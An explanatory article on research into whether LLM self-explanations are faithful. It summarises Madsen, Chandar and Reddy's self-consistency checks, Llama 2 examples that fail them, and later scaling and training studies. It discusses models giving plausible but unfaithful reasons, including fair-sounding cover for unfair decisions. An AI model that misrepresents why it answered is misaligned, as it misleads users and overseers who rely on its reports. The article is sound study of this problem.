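# Madsen, Chandar and Reddy on whether LLM self-explanations are faithful

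## The question the paper asks, and why it is hard to answer

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that generate text, and the public chat versions can explain their answers, often without being asked. Researchers call a model's explanation of its own output a self-explanation. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Andreas Madsen, Sarath Chandar and Siva Reddy of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, tried to measure whether self-explanations are faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect what produced the answer. They posted a first version in January 2024 and published the paper that August in the *Findings* volume of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They found that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the kind of explanation, and concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

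### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness, which the paper calls "interpretability-faithfulness", is how accurately an explanation reflects what led the model to its output. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant and writes that the applicant has too little experience. The résumé may well show little experience, and a recruiter may find the reason sensible. But if the model would have rejected the same résumé with ten more years of work on it, lack of experience was not the reason. The explanation is then unfaithful, even though it is plausible and correct about the résumé.

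Fact-checking an explanation is not enough to show whether it is faithful. Much of the research on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods, checks what a model writes against facts about the world. Madsen and colleagues point out that this works only for explanations about facts, and that even then it does not show how the model reached its answer.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy are concerned about misplaced confidence. A reader who finds an explanation convincing will tend to trust the answer that came with it, and if the explanation is unfaithful, that trust has no basis. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a doctor who uses a model to help with diagnosis and accepts its explanations without checking them. An unfaithful explanation could then lead to the wrong treatment.

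The way chat models are trained gives a reason to expect their explanations to be more plausible than faithful. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue that developers train these models on human judgements of what a good explanation looks like. The people making those judgements cannot see how the model works, so they can reward an explanation for being convincing but not for being faithful. In a doctoral thesis, *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*, Madsen (2024) adds that people also prefer explanations that sound fair, so this kind of training could teach a model to cover unfair behaviour with fair-sounding reasons. This argument about incentives makes unfaithful explanations likely, but it cannot show how common they are.

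There is also reason to think that self-explanations could be faithful. Before chat models, the explanation usually came from a separate program. A counterfactual generator, for instance, might learn from human-written explanations and use the classifier it was supposed to explain only to filter the results. With a self-explanation, the same weights (the numbers set by training) produce both the answer and the reasons, so the model could in principle draw on whatever produced the answer. Madsen and colleagues read a 2022 Anthropic study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, as evidence that models are poor at this. They also think models may not need this ability. If a model imitates human judgement well enough, both when it classifies and when it explains, its explanations would match its behaviour anyway.

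### Explanations that imply a test

Free-text explanations are hard to check. If a model writes that a candidate "does not seem the right fit", it is unclear what would have to be different for its answer to change. Madsen and colleagues therefore studied only explanations that imply something definite about how the model will behave on an edited input.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy use a hiring system as their running example. They recount that in 2018 Amazon found that "Women's chess club" on a résumé counted against an applicant, while "chess club" counted in the applicant's favour. A counterfactual explanation is an input edited to make the model give a different, stated answer, such as the same résumé with "Women's chess club" changed to "Chess club". A feature-attribution explanation lists the input words without which the model should be unable to answer, here perhaps "Women" and "BSc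 degree". A redaction explanation is a copy of the input in which the model has masked the words it needs to answer, so the résumé shows a blank in front of "chess club".

Faithful explanations would be useful in a case like this because the usual bias statistics require someone to suspect the bias first. An auditor who wants to compare outcomes for men and women needs to know the applicants' gender, and the law in many places restricts collecting it. Some biases are too unexpected for anyone to look for. The position paper on paradigms cites a hospital that needed people to type patient data into a computer but accepted only candidates with programming experience, and a clerk's job for which applicants failed if they had not mentioned floor-buffing. A faithful explanation that picked out "floor-buffing" would expose the problem at once.

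### Removing words and watching the confidence fall

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a true explanation to compare with the one the model wrote. The models are too complex for people to work out by hand why a given input led to a given output. For the same reason, Madsen and colleagues could not write true explanations to use as worked examples in their prompts.

Researchers had long got round the missing answer key by intervening on the input. An explanation algorithm first ranks the words of a text by their supposed importance to a classifier. The tester removes the top-ranked words, runs the classifier again and records how far its confidence has dropped. If *f*(*x*) is the classifier's confidence on the text *x*, and *x*₋ₖ is the text without its *k* most important words, the score is

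*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₋ₖ)

and a large value counts in the explanation's favour. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that "a dull film with one good joke" is a negative review. If its confidence falls to 40% without "dull", the score for that word is 0.55. If it falls only to 94% without "film", an explanation that put "film" at the top was a bad one. A companion test keeps only the important words and removes the rest, and there the confidence should hardly move.

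These tests have a known weakness. A text with words removed may look unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the classifier's confidence may drop for that reason alone. One remedy is to remove the words from the training data too and retrain the classifier, and Madsen's thesis develops a version of this. But retraining takes a lot of compute and requires access to the model.

With many chat models, outsiders can only send text in and get text back. The older tests used logits, the raw numerical scores behind a classifier's answer, which let the tester see a partial loss of confidence as well as a changed answer. Some explanation algorithms also need gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Companies that keep their models closed may provide neither logits nor gradients.

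### What happened with ChatGPT

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) tried to apply the old method anyway. They had ChatGPT label 100 random sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences, as positive or negative. In place of logits, they asked ChatGPT to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. They also asked it to give every word an importance score between −1 and 1, before the label in one version and after it in the other.

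Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's self-explanations with two standard methods. Occlusion removes one word at a time and records the change in the model's output. LIME removes many random sets of words and fits a linear regression to the changes. No method was clearly better. When ChatGPT gave its label first, the average drop in confidence was 0.27 for the self-explanations, 0.27 for LIME and 0.20 for occlusion. Huang and colleagues concluded that self-explanations perform "on par" with the traditional methods. Self-explanations are also much faster to produce, since LIME took about 20 minutes for each sentence.

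This result is less encouraging for self-explanations than it sounds, because the methods scored alike while disagreeing strongly about which words mattered. Either all of them were mediocre, or the test could not distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. Huang and colleagues found evidence for the second possibility in ChatGPT's importance values, which were coarse and round. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, yet ChatGPT used on average only 2.72 different values per sentence when it explained first, and 5.69 when it explained afterwards.

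Removing words also barely changed ChatGPT's stated confidence. It was 0.90 for "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", 0.80 without "ever" and "greatest", and still 0.80 when little more than "One of the movies" remained. When ChatGPT explained first, removing a single word left its confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words. Removing the word it had ranked highest reversed the label in 16% of cases when it explained first and 7% when it gave the label first. Earlier research had found a comparable figure of about 25% for RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model.

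Huang and colleagues showed ChatGPT what finer scores look like by putting sample scores of their own into the prompt. This did not help much, because ChatGPT copied the samples and so imitated the researchers' explanation. If the sample gave "the" a score of 0.163, ChatGPT was likely to give "the" 0.163 in new sentences too.

ChatGPT also sometimes refused to judge a sentence with words missing, so Huang and colleagues instructed it to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense. This let them keep collecting measurements, but the refusals were useful evidence. If a list of important words is faithful, a model should be unable to answer without those words.

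Madsen and colleagues describe the approach as ineffective for two reasons. The confidence and importance scores were not calibrated, meaning they did not track the strength of anything real, and ChatGPT tended not to choose a label when information was missing. Huang and colleagues judged their own work less harshly, blaming the evaluation methods more than the model. They remarked that a person could not put a precise number on the effect of removing one word from a twenty-word sentence either. Both groups agreed that self-explanations needed a different kind of test.

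Madsen and colleagues test explanations with a self-consistency check, which does not use logits (the model's numerical scores for possible outputs). The tester edits the input as the explanation implies, runs the model again in a new session (a separate conversation with no access to earlier ones), and sees whether the answer changes as it should. The model picks its answer from a short list of labels that includes "unknown", so a refusal to answer counts as a result. For example, if the model names the words important to its answer, the tester masks them, and the model then answers "unknown", the explanation passes. Anyone who can send text to a model can run this check, but each explanation only passes or fails, whereas logits would have shown degrees.

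### The paper in Madsen's research

The study of self-explanations is part of a larger project on how to get reliably faithful explanations of language models. The position paper on paradigms sets out the general case. Interpretability, the study of how to explain models in terms people can understand, has two established schools. The intrinsic school holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, so it builds models whose structure is itself the explanation, such as decision trees. The post-hoc school applies explanation methods to finished models. Madsen and colleagues argue that both have disappointed, because supposedly interpretable models often contain large parts that nobody can interpret, and researchers repeatedly propose post-hoc methods with enthusiasm that other researchers then debunk.

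The position paper puts forward three newer directions. The first is to train a model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. The second is to build models for which an explanation's faithfulness is easy to measure. The third is self-explanation, which the paper warns "can be quite dangerous" without solid evidence of faithfulness, because a black box produces both the answer and the explanation. The paper reports no known way to make self-explanations faithful.

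Madsen's thesis, from November 2024, follows up two of these directions and reaches opposite conclusions about them. To make measurable models, Madsen changed the last stage of training for RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in blanks. In each batch, half of the examples had a random share of their words masked, anywhere from none to all, and the other half were left whole. Text with missing words is then no longer unusual for the model, which removes the main objection to word-removal tests. Accuracy did not drop on any of 16 datasets. All but one of the explanation methods Madsen tried on these models were faithful on every dataset, whereas on ordinary models faithfulness had varied with the model and the task. On one artificial question-answering task, several methods came within 4% of the theoretical best. Madsen concludes that measurable models answer the thesis's question of how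 to provide faithful explanations for general-purpose language models and be sure they are faithful.

The thesis accepts that better explanations and a more accurate test probably both contribute to the gain, but it is less clear how much comes from each. The method is also meant for models like RoBERTa that fill in blanks. Chat models generate text one word at a time, and Madsen leaves giving them the same tolerance for masked input to future work. So the successful half of the thesis does not yet apply to the models that people ask for explanations.

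Madsen's thesis concludes that self-explanations might become a reliable source of faithful explanations but currently are not. It suggests using a measure such as the self-consistency check as a training reward, so that training rewards explanations that pass the check and not only those that people like. To guard against a model that merely learns the test, the thesis proposes training on counterfactual explanations alone and then checking whether feature-attribution and redaction explanations also improve. If they did, there would be some reason to hope that free-text explanations, which the check cannot test, had improved too.

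## How the three self-consistency checks work

Madsen and colleagues tried their self-consistency checks on several kinds of text. The four steps are easiest to follow with film reviews.

### The four steps

Madsen and colleagues first asked the model to classify the sentiment of a review as "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown". They also told the model that [REDACTED] might stand in for missing words, although nothing had been redacted yet.

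Next they asked for an explanation. For a counterfactual explanation, the model had to edit the review to express the opposite sentiment, with as few edits as possible. For a feature-attribution explanation, it had to list the most important words, so that nobody could determine the sentiment without them. For a redaction explanation, it had to copy out the review with [REDACTED] in place of those words. All three prompts also told the model not to explain its answer, because free-text commentary takes time to generate and the checks cannot test it. If a model added commentary anyway, the researchers removed it.

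The third step produces the edited review. Counterfactual and redaction explanations are already edited reviews. For feature attribution, a program replaces the listed words in the review with [REDACTED]. Deleting the words would leave ungrammatical text, and the model might react to the bad grammar instead of the missing information. Some tasks also include a question, a set of possible answers or a second text, which the edits don't change.

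Finally, the model classifies the edited review in a new session, using the same prompt as before. The old session contains the request for, say, a positive version, and that request alone might lead the model to answer "positive".

| Explanation | Edited text | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The model's rewritten version | The answer the researchers requested |
| Feature attribution | The original with the listed words masked | "Unknown" |
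| Redaction | The model's own masked copy | "Unknown" |

Without "unknown" as an option, the model would have to pick another label even if almost none of a masked review remained. The counterfactual check needs neither "unknown" nor the notice about [REDACTED], but Madsen and colleagues kept both so they could use the same classification prompt throughout. As a precaution, they also had Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, classify the original texts without the notice, and its accuracy changed little.

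The paper does not specify how it scores "neutral" on a masked review. Madsen's thesis repeats the general rule that the model must be unable to classify the text, and the guide to the paper's code, which appears in Ecosyste.ms' *Interpretability faithfulness and introspection in conversational LLMs*, does not settle this. If "neutral" counts as an ordinary label, the explanation fails because the model has classified the text. But a review without its opinions may really be neutral, in which case the answer suggests that the masked words carried the sentiment. The choice affects only the scores for film reviews, since the other tasks do not offer "neutral".

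### Explaining without seeing the answer

The diagram that opens the paper shows a slightly different procedure. Llama 2 70B rejects a job applicant and then, in the same session, edits the résumé, with a limit of five words, so that its answer would be "yes". It changes a biology degree to a computer science degree, and in a second session it accepts the new résumé. The appendix, which has examples of every prompt in the study, shows three separate sessions for the classification, the explanation and the check, and its prompts have no five-word limit.

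When the model writes its explanation, it cannot see its earlier answer, and the prompt does not mention that answer. The model receives a review and a request, such as to make the review positive. By contrast, people usually read a chat model's answer first and then ask about it. The researchers in *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 study of self-explanations, followed that order and prompted models to explain their previous output.

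Using separate sessions prevents the earlier answer from influencing the explanation. But a pass is then evidence that the model can predict how it will respond to an edited text, and only indirectly evidence that it can explain an answer it has already given.

### The faithfulness score

The faithfulness score is the share of usable explanations that pass. An explanation is usable if the model classified the original text correctly and then wrote an actual explanation, not a refusal such as "As an AI model I cannot do that." For *N* texts, the score is

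*P* / (*N* − *W* − *R*)

where *W* is the number of texts the model classified wrongly, *R* is the number it classified correctly but gave no usable explanation for, and *P* is the number of usable explanations that passed. To take an invented example, suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and refuses to explain 50 of those. That leaves 850 usable explanations. If 510 of them pass, the score is 510/850, or 60%. Neither the 100 mistakes nor the 50 refusals lower it.

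Madsen and colleagues dropped texts that the model classified wrongly, because an explanation of one of these can pass the check without explaining anything. Suppose a model calls a positive review negative. The researchers ask for a version with the opposite of the correct label, which here is negative. The model can return the review unchanged and call it negative again in the new session, and the explanation would pass.

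This problem affects only counterfactual explanations, but the researchers dropped the misclassified texts from all three checks. They could have kept those texts by asking for the opposite of the model's own answer. Excluding them is a loss, because wrong answers are often the ones that most need explaining. It also means each model's score is based on a different set of texts. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes comparisons harder, and that the remaining texts may contain too many of one class.

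### Six versions of each prompt

A failed check is hard to interpret because a different prompt might have led to an explanation that passed, so Madsen and colleagues consider failures less informative than passes. But ordinary users phrase requests in many ways and may not question the explanations they get. The researchers therefore want explanations to be faithful whatever the wording, and they regard even one prompt that leads to unfaithful explanations as a significant problem.

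To test this, they wrote six versions of the prompts for each kind of explanation, combining three "personas" with two wordings. With the objective persona, they asked what the review's sentiment was. With the "you" persona, they asked how the model would classify the review, and with the "human" persona, how a human would. They thought "you" might matter if models have some knowledge of their own behaviour.

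The two wordings depend on the kind of explanation. For counterfactuals, the researchers either named the sentiment they wanted or asked for the opposite of the current one. For feature attribution and redaction, they marked missing words with either [REDACTED] or [REMOVED]. The guide on Ecosyste.ms shows that the code has separate persona settings for the classification and explanation prompts, but the two personas always match in the appendix examples.

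Madsen and colleagues tested all six versions only on Llama 2 70B. For the other models, they used the objective persona, named the target sentiment and marked gaps with [REDACTED]. They ran each prompt once, with the settings of a public chat service from the AI company Hugging Face. These included a low temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random. They judged that further runs would cost a lot and change little. The six versions therefore test whether faithfulness depends on the wording, but not whether it varies between runs of the same prompt.

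### One film review, three checks

The appendix shows all the checks applied to Llama 2 70B on one short review. The reviewer calls a film about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly "awful" and the "worst" in a long time, and complains that it seems to take place in America and that Kelly has an Irish accent. Llama 2 correctly answered "negative".

Madsen and colleagues asked Llama 2 to make the review positive with as few edits as possible, and it turned the 50-word review into an 89-word recommendation. It described Kelly as "an iconic figure in Australian history", presented the accent as an artistic liberty, and wrote that the American look added to "the wild west atmosphere". The counterfactual explanation passed the check because Llama 2 classified the new version as positive in a new session.

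A rewrite can pass the check even if it changes far more than it needs to. When nearly every phrase has changed, a reader cannot tell which change mattered, so this explanation reveals little about the original answer. When the researchers asked only for the opposite sentiment, without naming it, Llama 2 stayed closer to the original, and its rewrite also passed. It changed "awful" to "fantastic" and "worst" to "best", although it also made the story American and Kelly Irish.

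The feature-attribution explanation listed "awful" and "worst", which are probably the words most people would choose. With those two words masked, Llama 2 still answered "negative", so the explanation failed the check. The masked review still contained the complaints about the setting and the accent, and the "but" before "this movie is [REDACTED]". "Awful" and "worst" may well have influenced the original answer, but they weren't necessary for it, so the list was too short.

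Longer lists are more likely to pass for the same reason. A redaction explanation that masked the whole review would presumably pass. Madsen and colleagues accept that it would count as faithful but be of little use, and they report that models did not do this in practice.

The redaction explanation failed more clearly. Llama 2 masked "Kelly", "America" and "Irish" but left "awful" and "worst" in place, then answered "negative" again. Its choice of words to mask contradicts the list of important words it gave for the same review. Someone might black out the masked words to hide a person's identity, so Llama 2 may have taken "redact" in its everyday sense. The [REMOVED] version doesn't rule this out, because its prompt also told the model to "redact" words. Madsen and colleagues concede that they cannot fully verify that models understand the prompts, and they treat any misunderstanding as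 a limitation of the model.

The wording made no difference to the outcome for this review. In all six versions, the counterfactual explanation passed and the other two failed.

### Two failures that are harder to judge

In another task, the model decides whether a statement follows from a paragraph. In the appendix example, the statement is "Microsoft's Hotmail has raised its storage capacity to 250MB", and the paragraph reports such an increase. Llama 2 answered "yes". Madsen and colleagues then asked for an edit that would make the statement no longer follow, and Llama 2 replaced the increase with "a change in its storage policy". The edit did what they asked, but the explanation failed because Llama 2 answered "unknown" in the new session and the pass rule required "no".

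"No" and "unknown" are both defensible answers for a paragraph that never mentions 250MB, because the prompt offers "no" for a statement that does not follow and "unknown" for a question that the model cannot answer. The explanation failed because the prompt offered "unknown", an option that the counterfactual check did not need. Only one of the six versions passed. In that version, which used the "human" persona, Llama 2 kept the increase, left out the figure and answered "no". In another version, it wrote that Microsoft was *reducing* the allowance to 250MB, which contradicts the statement, but still answered "unknown".

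The other example comes from bAbI, a collection of artificial stories with simple questions. The story is "Mary went back to the office. Then, John went back to the bathroom." The question is where Mary is, and the possible answers are "hallway", "office" and "unknown". Llama 2 answered "office". In its redaction explanation, it masked both locations, so the sentence about Mary read "Mary went back to the [REDACTED]". The explanation failed because Llama 2 still answered "office", even though nothing in the redacted story reveals where Mary is.

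A redaction explanation implies that the model cannot answer without the masked words. Here it could, so the explanation seems to be wrong, rather than the second answer. The counterfactual explanation also suggests that the answer did not depend on the word "office". Llama 2 changed the story to "Mary went back to the hallway", and in the new session it still answered "office".

The feature-attribution explanation passed, but for no obvious reason. Llama 2 listed "back" and "office", and answered "unknown" when those words were masked. Unlike the redaction explanation, this one hid "back" and left John's location visible, but neither difference should affect where Mary is.

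One version of the Mary example passed because a leftover remark revealed the requested answer, which the new session is meant to hide from the model. In this version, the researchers used the "human" persona and asked for a different answer without naming it. Llama 2 moved Mary to the hallway and added that a human would now probably answer "hallway". Madsen and colleagues say that they removed such commentary and checked every extraction by hand, but this remark stayed in the text that Llama 2 classified in the new session. Llama 2 answered "hallway", so the explanation passed. Llama 2 also moved Mary to the hallway in the other five versions, but all five failed.

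## What the checks found, and what later studies found with them

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy ran the three checks on five downloadable chat models from 2023: Llama 2 with 70 billion and 7 billion parameters (70B and 7B), Falcon 40B and 7B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral. No model gave faithful explanations of every kind on every task, and the kind that worked best for one model often worked badly for another.

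### Four tasks

| Test set | Task | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Judge the sentiment of a film review | 25,000 |
| bAbI-1 | Work out where a person is in a short artificial story | 1,000 |
| MCTest | Answer a multiple-choice question about a longer story | 600 |
| RTE | Decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph | 277 |

The researchers developed their prompts on separate training texts and took one output per prompt, at a temperature of 0.1. Using a single output matters most for the RTE dataset, which is so small that chance alone could move a score near 50% by about six points either way, even if every text counted toward the score.

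The faithfulness score leaves out texts that the model misclassified, so many texts did not count. Most of the models were less accurate on most of the tasks than models trained for a single task. Falcon 40B was slightly less accurate than Falcon 7B, which surprised the researchers. They could not explain it, and blamed the complexity of the models and the lack of documentation.

### Which explanations passed

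The paper and Madsen's thesis present the faithfulness scores as charts and describe the main patterns in words. On film reviews, the most faithful kind of explanation depended on the model. Llama 2 did best with counterfactual explanations, Mistral with feature attribution and Falcon 40B with redaction.

Llama 2 and Mistral wrote consistently faithful counterfactuals only for film reviews. Falcon did not do well at them on any task. Llama 2 70B's failed edit to the story about Mary comes from a task where its counterfactuals were unreliable.

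With feature attribution, Llama 2 70B's results were almost the opposite. Its lists of important words were faithful on RTE and bAbI-1, but not on film reviews or MCTest. Madsen and colleagues consider bAbI-1 easy because a person would need only two words, a name and a place, to answer the question. A film review usually expresses its opinion several times, so a model can often still classify it after the listed words are removed, as Llama 2 did with the review of the Ned Kelly film.

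On film reviews, Mistral 7B did far better at listing the important words than any other model, including Llama 2 70B, which is ten times its size. Part of its lead could come from naming more words, since a longer list has an advantage on repetitive texts.

The redaction scores resembled those for feature attribution, as expected, since both explanations make the same claim about the model. For Llama 2 70B they were nearly identical. Falcon 40B did much better than the other models at redaction on film reviews and MCTest, but worse than Falcon 7B on bAbI-1, where few words matter. Madsen and colleagues suggest that redaction may be the easier format, since language models probably have built-in mechanisms for copying text. A redaction passes only if the model answers "unknown", and Falcon 40B got its high scores even though its standard instructions described an assistant that "will never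 decline to answer a question".

A model might answer "unknown" only because masked text is unfamiliar to it. Madsen's thesis addresses this worry by comparing redaction with feature attribution. In redaction, the model writes the masked text itself, so Madsen argues that the text should be familiar to it. Because the two had similar scores, Madsen concludes that masking causes no problem for feature attribution either. The similar scores are weak support for this, because both checks use the same [REDACTED] marker and a model can produce text that is unusual for it.

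### Size and wording

Larger models generally gave more faithful explanations. Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B, for instance, were very poor at listing important words. But Falcon often broke the pattern, especially with counterfactuals, and so did Mistral 7B on film reviews. Two sizes from each of two model families are also too few to establish a trend.

The wording of the prompts mattered little for Llama 2 70B, the only model that received all six versions. Asking how "you" or "a human" would classify a text hardly affected faithfulness. For counterfactuals on bAbI-1 and MCTest, however, it mattered whether the researchers named the answer they wanted or only asked for a different one. Madsen's thesis attributes this to the number of acceptable answers. If a story offers several locations, any new one satisfies the vaguer request, but only the named one satisfies the specific request.

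Madsen and colleagues welcomed this stability, which also makes it less likely that one unlucky phrasing caused Llama 2 70B's failures. Madsen and others had earlier found that the faithfulness of explanation algorithms for older language models also depended on the model and task.

### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Other prompts might have worked better, so Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the models are incapable of explaining themselves. They still think the difficulty of getting faithful explanations is a safety concern, because people find the models' explanations convincing. They also concede that two of the three kinds of explanation they studied, feature attribution and redaction, are very similar, which limits the study's variety. They knew of no other kinds that a self-consistency check could test.

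Dropping the misclassified texts also complicates comparisons, because a less accurate model's score may describe only the easier cases.

The paper does not cover ChatGPT or GPT-4, although the checks would work on them. Madsen and colleagues excluded these models partly because OpenAI updated them often and the researchers could not choose a fixed version, so nobody could have reproduced the results. The licence also contained an unlimited indemnity clause, and they feared they might have to pay damages if they hurt the company by showing that the explanations were unfaithful. They thought this personal risk would compromise their judgement.

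### Newer models and the counterfactual check

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested the effect of model size more thoroughly. They adapted the counterfactual check to four models from Meta's Llama 3 family and six from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, all from 2024. The models classified film reviews and judged whether one sentence follows from the other in pairs from the e-SNLI dataset. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that passed with the basic prompt.

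| Model | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3B | 43.7% | 20.7% |
| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen 3B | 21.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9% | 84.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Across all their experiments, Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in model size goes with a gain of about 12 percentage points, but much of the gain comes at smaller model sizes. On film reviews, Llama gained 77 points over the three doublings from 1B to 8B and fewer than 3 points over the next three. Qwen levelled off between 32B and 72B on both tasks.

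These scores are not comparable with those of Madsen and colleagues, because the models could answer only "positive" or "negative" for a review and "yes" or "no" for e-SNLI. Without "unknown" as an option, Llama 2 would have had to choose one of two answers for its vague rewrite of the Hotmail story, and the rewrite might have passed. Kalyvas and colleagues found that Llama 70B passed 87.2% of the time on e-SNLI, whereas Llama 2 70B had not been consistently faithful on the similar RTE task. The newer model may be better at explaining itself, but some of the difference may come from having fewer possible answers.

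Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for the opposite of the model's own answer, right or wrong, and counted any change of answer as a pass. This let them keep the misclassified texts. In one example from their appendix, the text is "An animal is running outside" and the model wrongly accepts that it follows that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field. Madsen and colleagues would presumably have dropped this case. The model then changes "animal" to "cat", answers "no" and passes. The edit is a plausible clue that the model's mistake was to take the animal for a dog.

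Because the check scores only whether the answer changes, a model that classifies nearly every review as positive will almost never pass, however good its edits are. The 3.0% for the smallest Llama model could therefore reflect bad edits, a classifier that hardly responds to them, or both.

The basic prompt, given in a separate session, told the model how it had classified the text. In a second version, the researchers asked for the edit in the same conversation as the original answer, which is closer to how people use chat models. This version had the highest pass rate in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. On film reviews, it raised Llama 8B's pass rate from 79.9% to 96.5% but lowered Qwen 72B's from 94.0% to 84.9%. Madsen and colleagues did not include the earlier answer in the conversation, so their procedure may have understated how well some models can do when it is included.

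In a third version, the model first listed the words behind its answer and then changed only those words. Kalyvas and colleagues write that this lowered faithfulness, but in their own scores this version beat the basic prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations. The clearest declines were in the three largest Qwen models, which did worse on both tasks. Naming the important words first seems to have hurt those models, perhaps because it ruled out other edits that would have changed the answer.

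### Training models to pass

Madsen and colleagues had suggested training models for faithfulness on one kind of explanation and testing whether the others improved too. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried a version of this on two chat models based on Llama 2, Tulu-2 7B and 13B. The tasks were judging the sentiment of Twitter posts (Sentiment140), deciding whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) and sorting news headlines by topic (AGNews).

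Since nobody has true explanations to train on, Doi and colleagues built approximate ones from the models' behaviour. They used a form of occlusion, masking one word at a time, to find the word that most supported the model's answer, and based all three explanations on it. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate", so the feature-attribution explanation is "hate" and the redaction is "I [REDACTED] waking up early". For the counterfactual, the researchers had a Tulu-2 model fill the gap with a word that would lead to its second most likely answer, such as "love".

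Most of these constructed explanations also failed the check. In a sample of 1,000 Sentiment140 posts, 30.4% of the feature-attribution explanations built for the 13B model passed, compared with 13.4% of those the model wrote unaided. The figures for counterfactuals were 43.5% and 33.5%. The scores were low partly because each explanation could involve only one word, and partly because the models had no "unknown" option, so masking a word counted only if it changed the model's answer. If masking leaves a post's sentiment unclear, the model may still repeat its first answer.

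For each kind of explanation and each task, the researchers trained the models on about 50,000 of these examples, mixed with 10,000 from the models' original training to keep them from forgetting other skills. The table shows what share of the 13B model's explanations passed before and after training.

| Explanation | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
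| Redaction | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Counterfactual | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Scores for counterfactuals and redactions on SNLI fell. With the 7B model, only the score for feature attribution on AGNews fell, from 24.8% to 19.9%. In total, 15 of the 18 scores rose, but only one ended above 50%. Training the models on the correct labels for the tasks, without explanations, produced small gains or declines in most cases, so the improvement seems to come from the explanations rather than from extra practice at classifying.

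The largest gain, for counterfactuals on Sentiment140, comes from comparing two very different sets of texts, because Doi and colleagues left out any explanation that broke the instructions, for example by changing more than one word. Only 1,072 of the 5,000 test posts led to a usable counterfactual before training, and 4,516 did afterwards, so much of what the model learned was to follow the format. Across all 5,000 posts, the share with a counterfactual that was both usable and faithful rose from about 6% to about 54%.

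Some of the other gains may have come from a drop in the model's accuracy. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but after training on feature attribution, the 13B model's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 59.7% on AGNews and from 81.4% to 65.3% on SNLI. A less reliable classifier may change its answer more readily when a word is removed, in which case its explanations would pass the check more often without being any better. This concern doesn't apply to the counterfactuals on Sentiment140, where accuracy rose.

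Doi and colleagues also lifted the one-word limit on Sentiment140. The 13B model trained on single words still outperformed the untrained one, scoring 43.5% rather than 23.4% on feature attribution and 49.7% rather than 34.5% on counterfactuals. When they compared only explanations with the same number of words, the advantage was consistent only for feature attribution. Training on feature attribution also transferred best to new tasks. A 13B model trained to name important words in Twitter posts gained 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 on AGNews, while models trained on redactions or counterfactuals did poorly on tasks outside their training.

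Madsen's thesis also suggested using the check as a reward in training. Two later studies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, for related goals. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that their descriptions of their own behaviour match what they do. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues insert a word or phrase into a question, then reward the model for mentioning it only if it changed the answer. In their two 8-billion-parameter models, the correlation between the insertion's effect and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. Unlike the self-consistency checks, their method works on free-text explanations.

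Doi and colleagues found that training a model on one kind of explanation can improve its scores on others, which Madsen and colleagues had hoped would show a general ability to explain. On Sentiment140, the 13B model trained only to name the most important word also scored higher on redactions and counterfactuals than the untrained model. But the redaction result is based on 175 usable explanations out of 5,000 posts. A model trained on redactions produced just 96 usable counterfactuals on Sentiment140 and 30 on AGNews.

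To see whether the models had just learned a trick for passing, Doi and colleagues looked at which words appeared most often in explanations that passed. A model trained on sentiment named words such as "not" and "hate" in Twitter posts, but "Iraq" and "Google" in headlines. The researchers took this as a sign that it was not following a fixed rule. This is weak evidence, because a model that simply picked the most distinctive word would show the same difference. All three kinds of training explanation were also based on the same single influential word, so transfer between them is a much smaller step than transfer to a free-text explanation.

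## Objections to the checks, and the paper's place in the wider debate

### Do the checks measure faithfulness?

Madsen and colleagues judge an explanation by what the model writes, without looking at the computation behind it. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests of this kind only measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. They define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind the answer. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could use some of its parameters to classify a review and others to explain the classification, and the two outputs might still agree. The final version of their paper lists the study by Madsen and colleagues among newer work with the same limitation.

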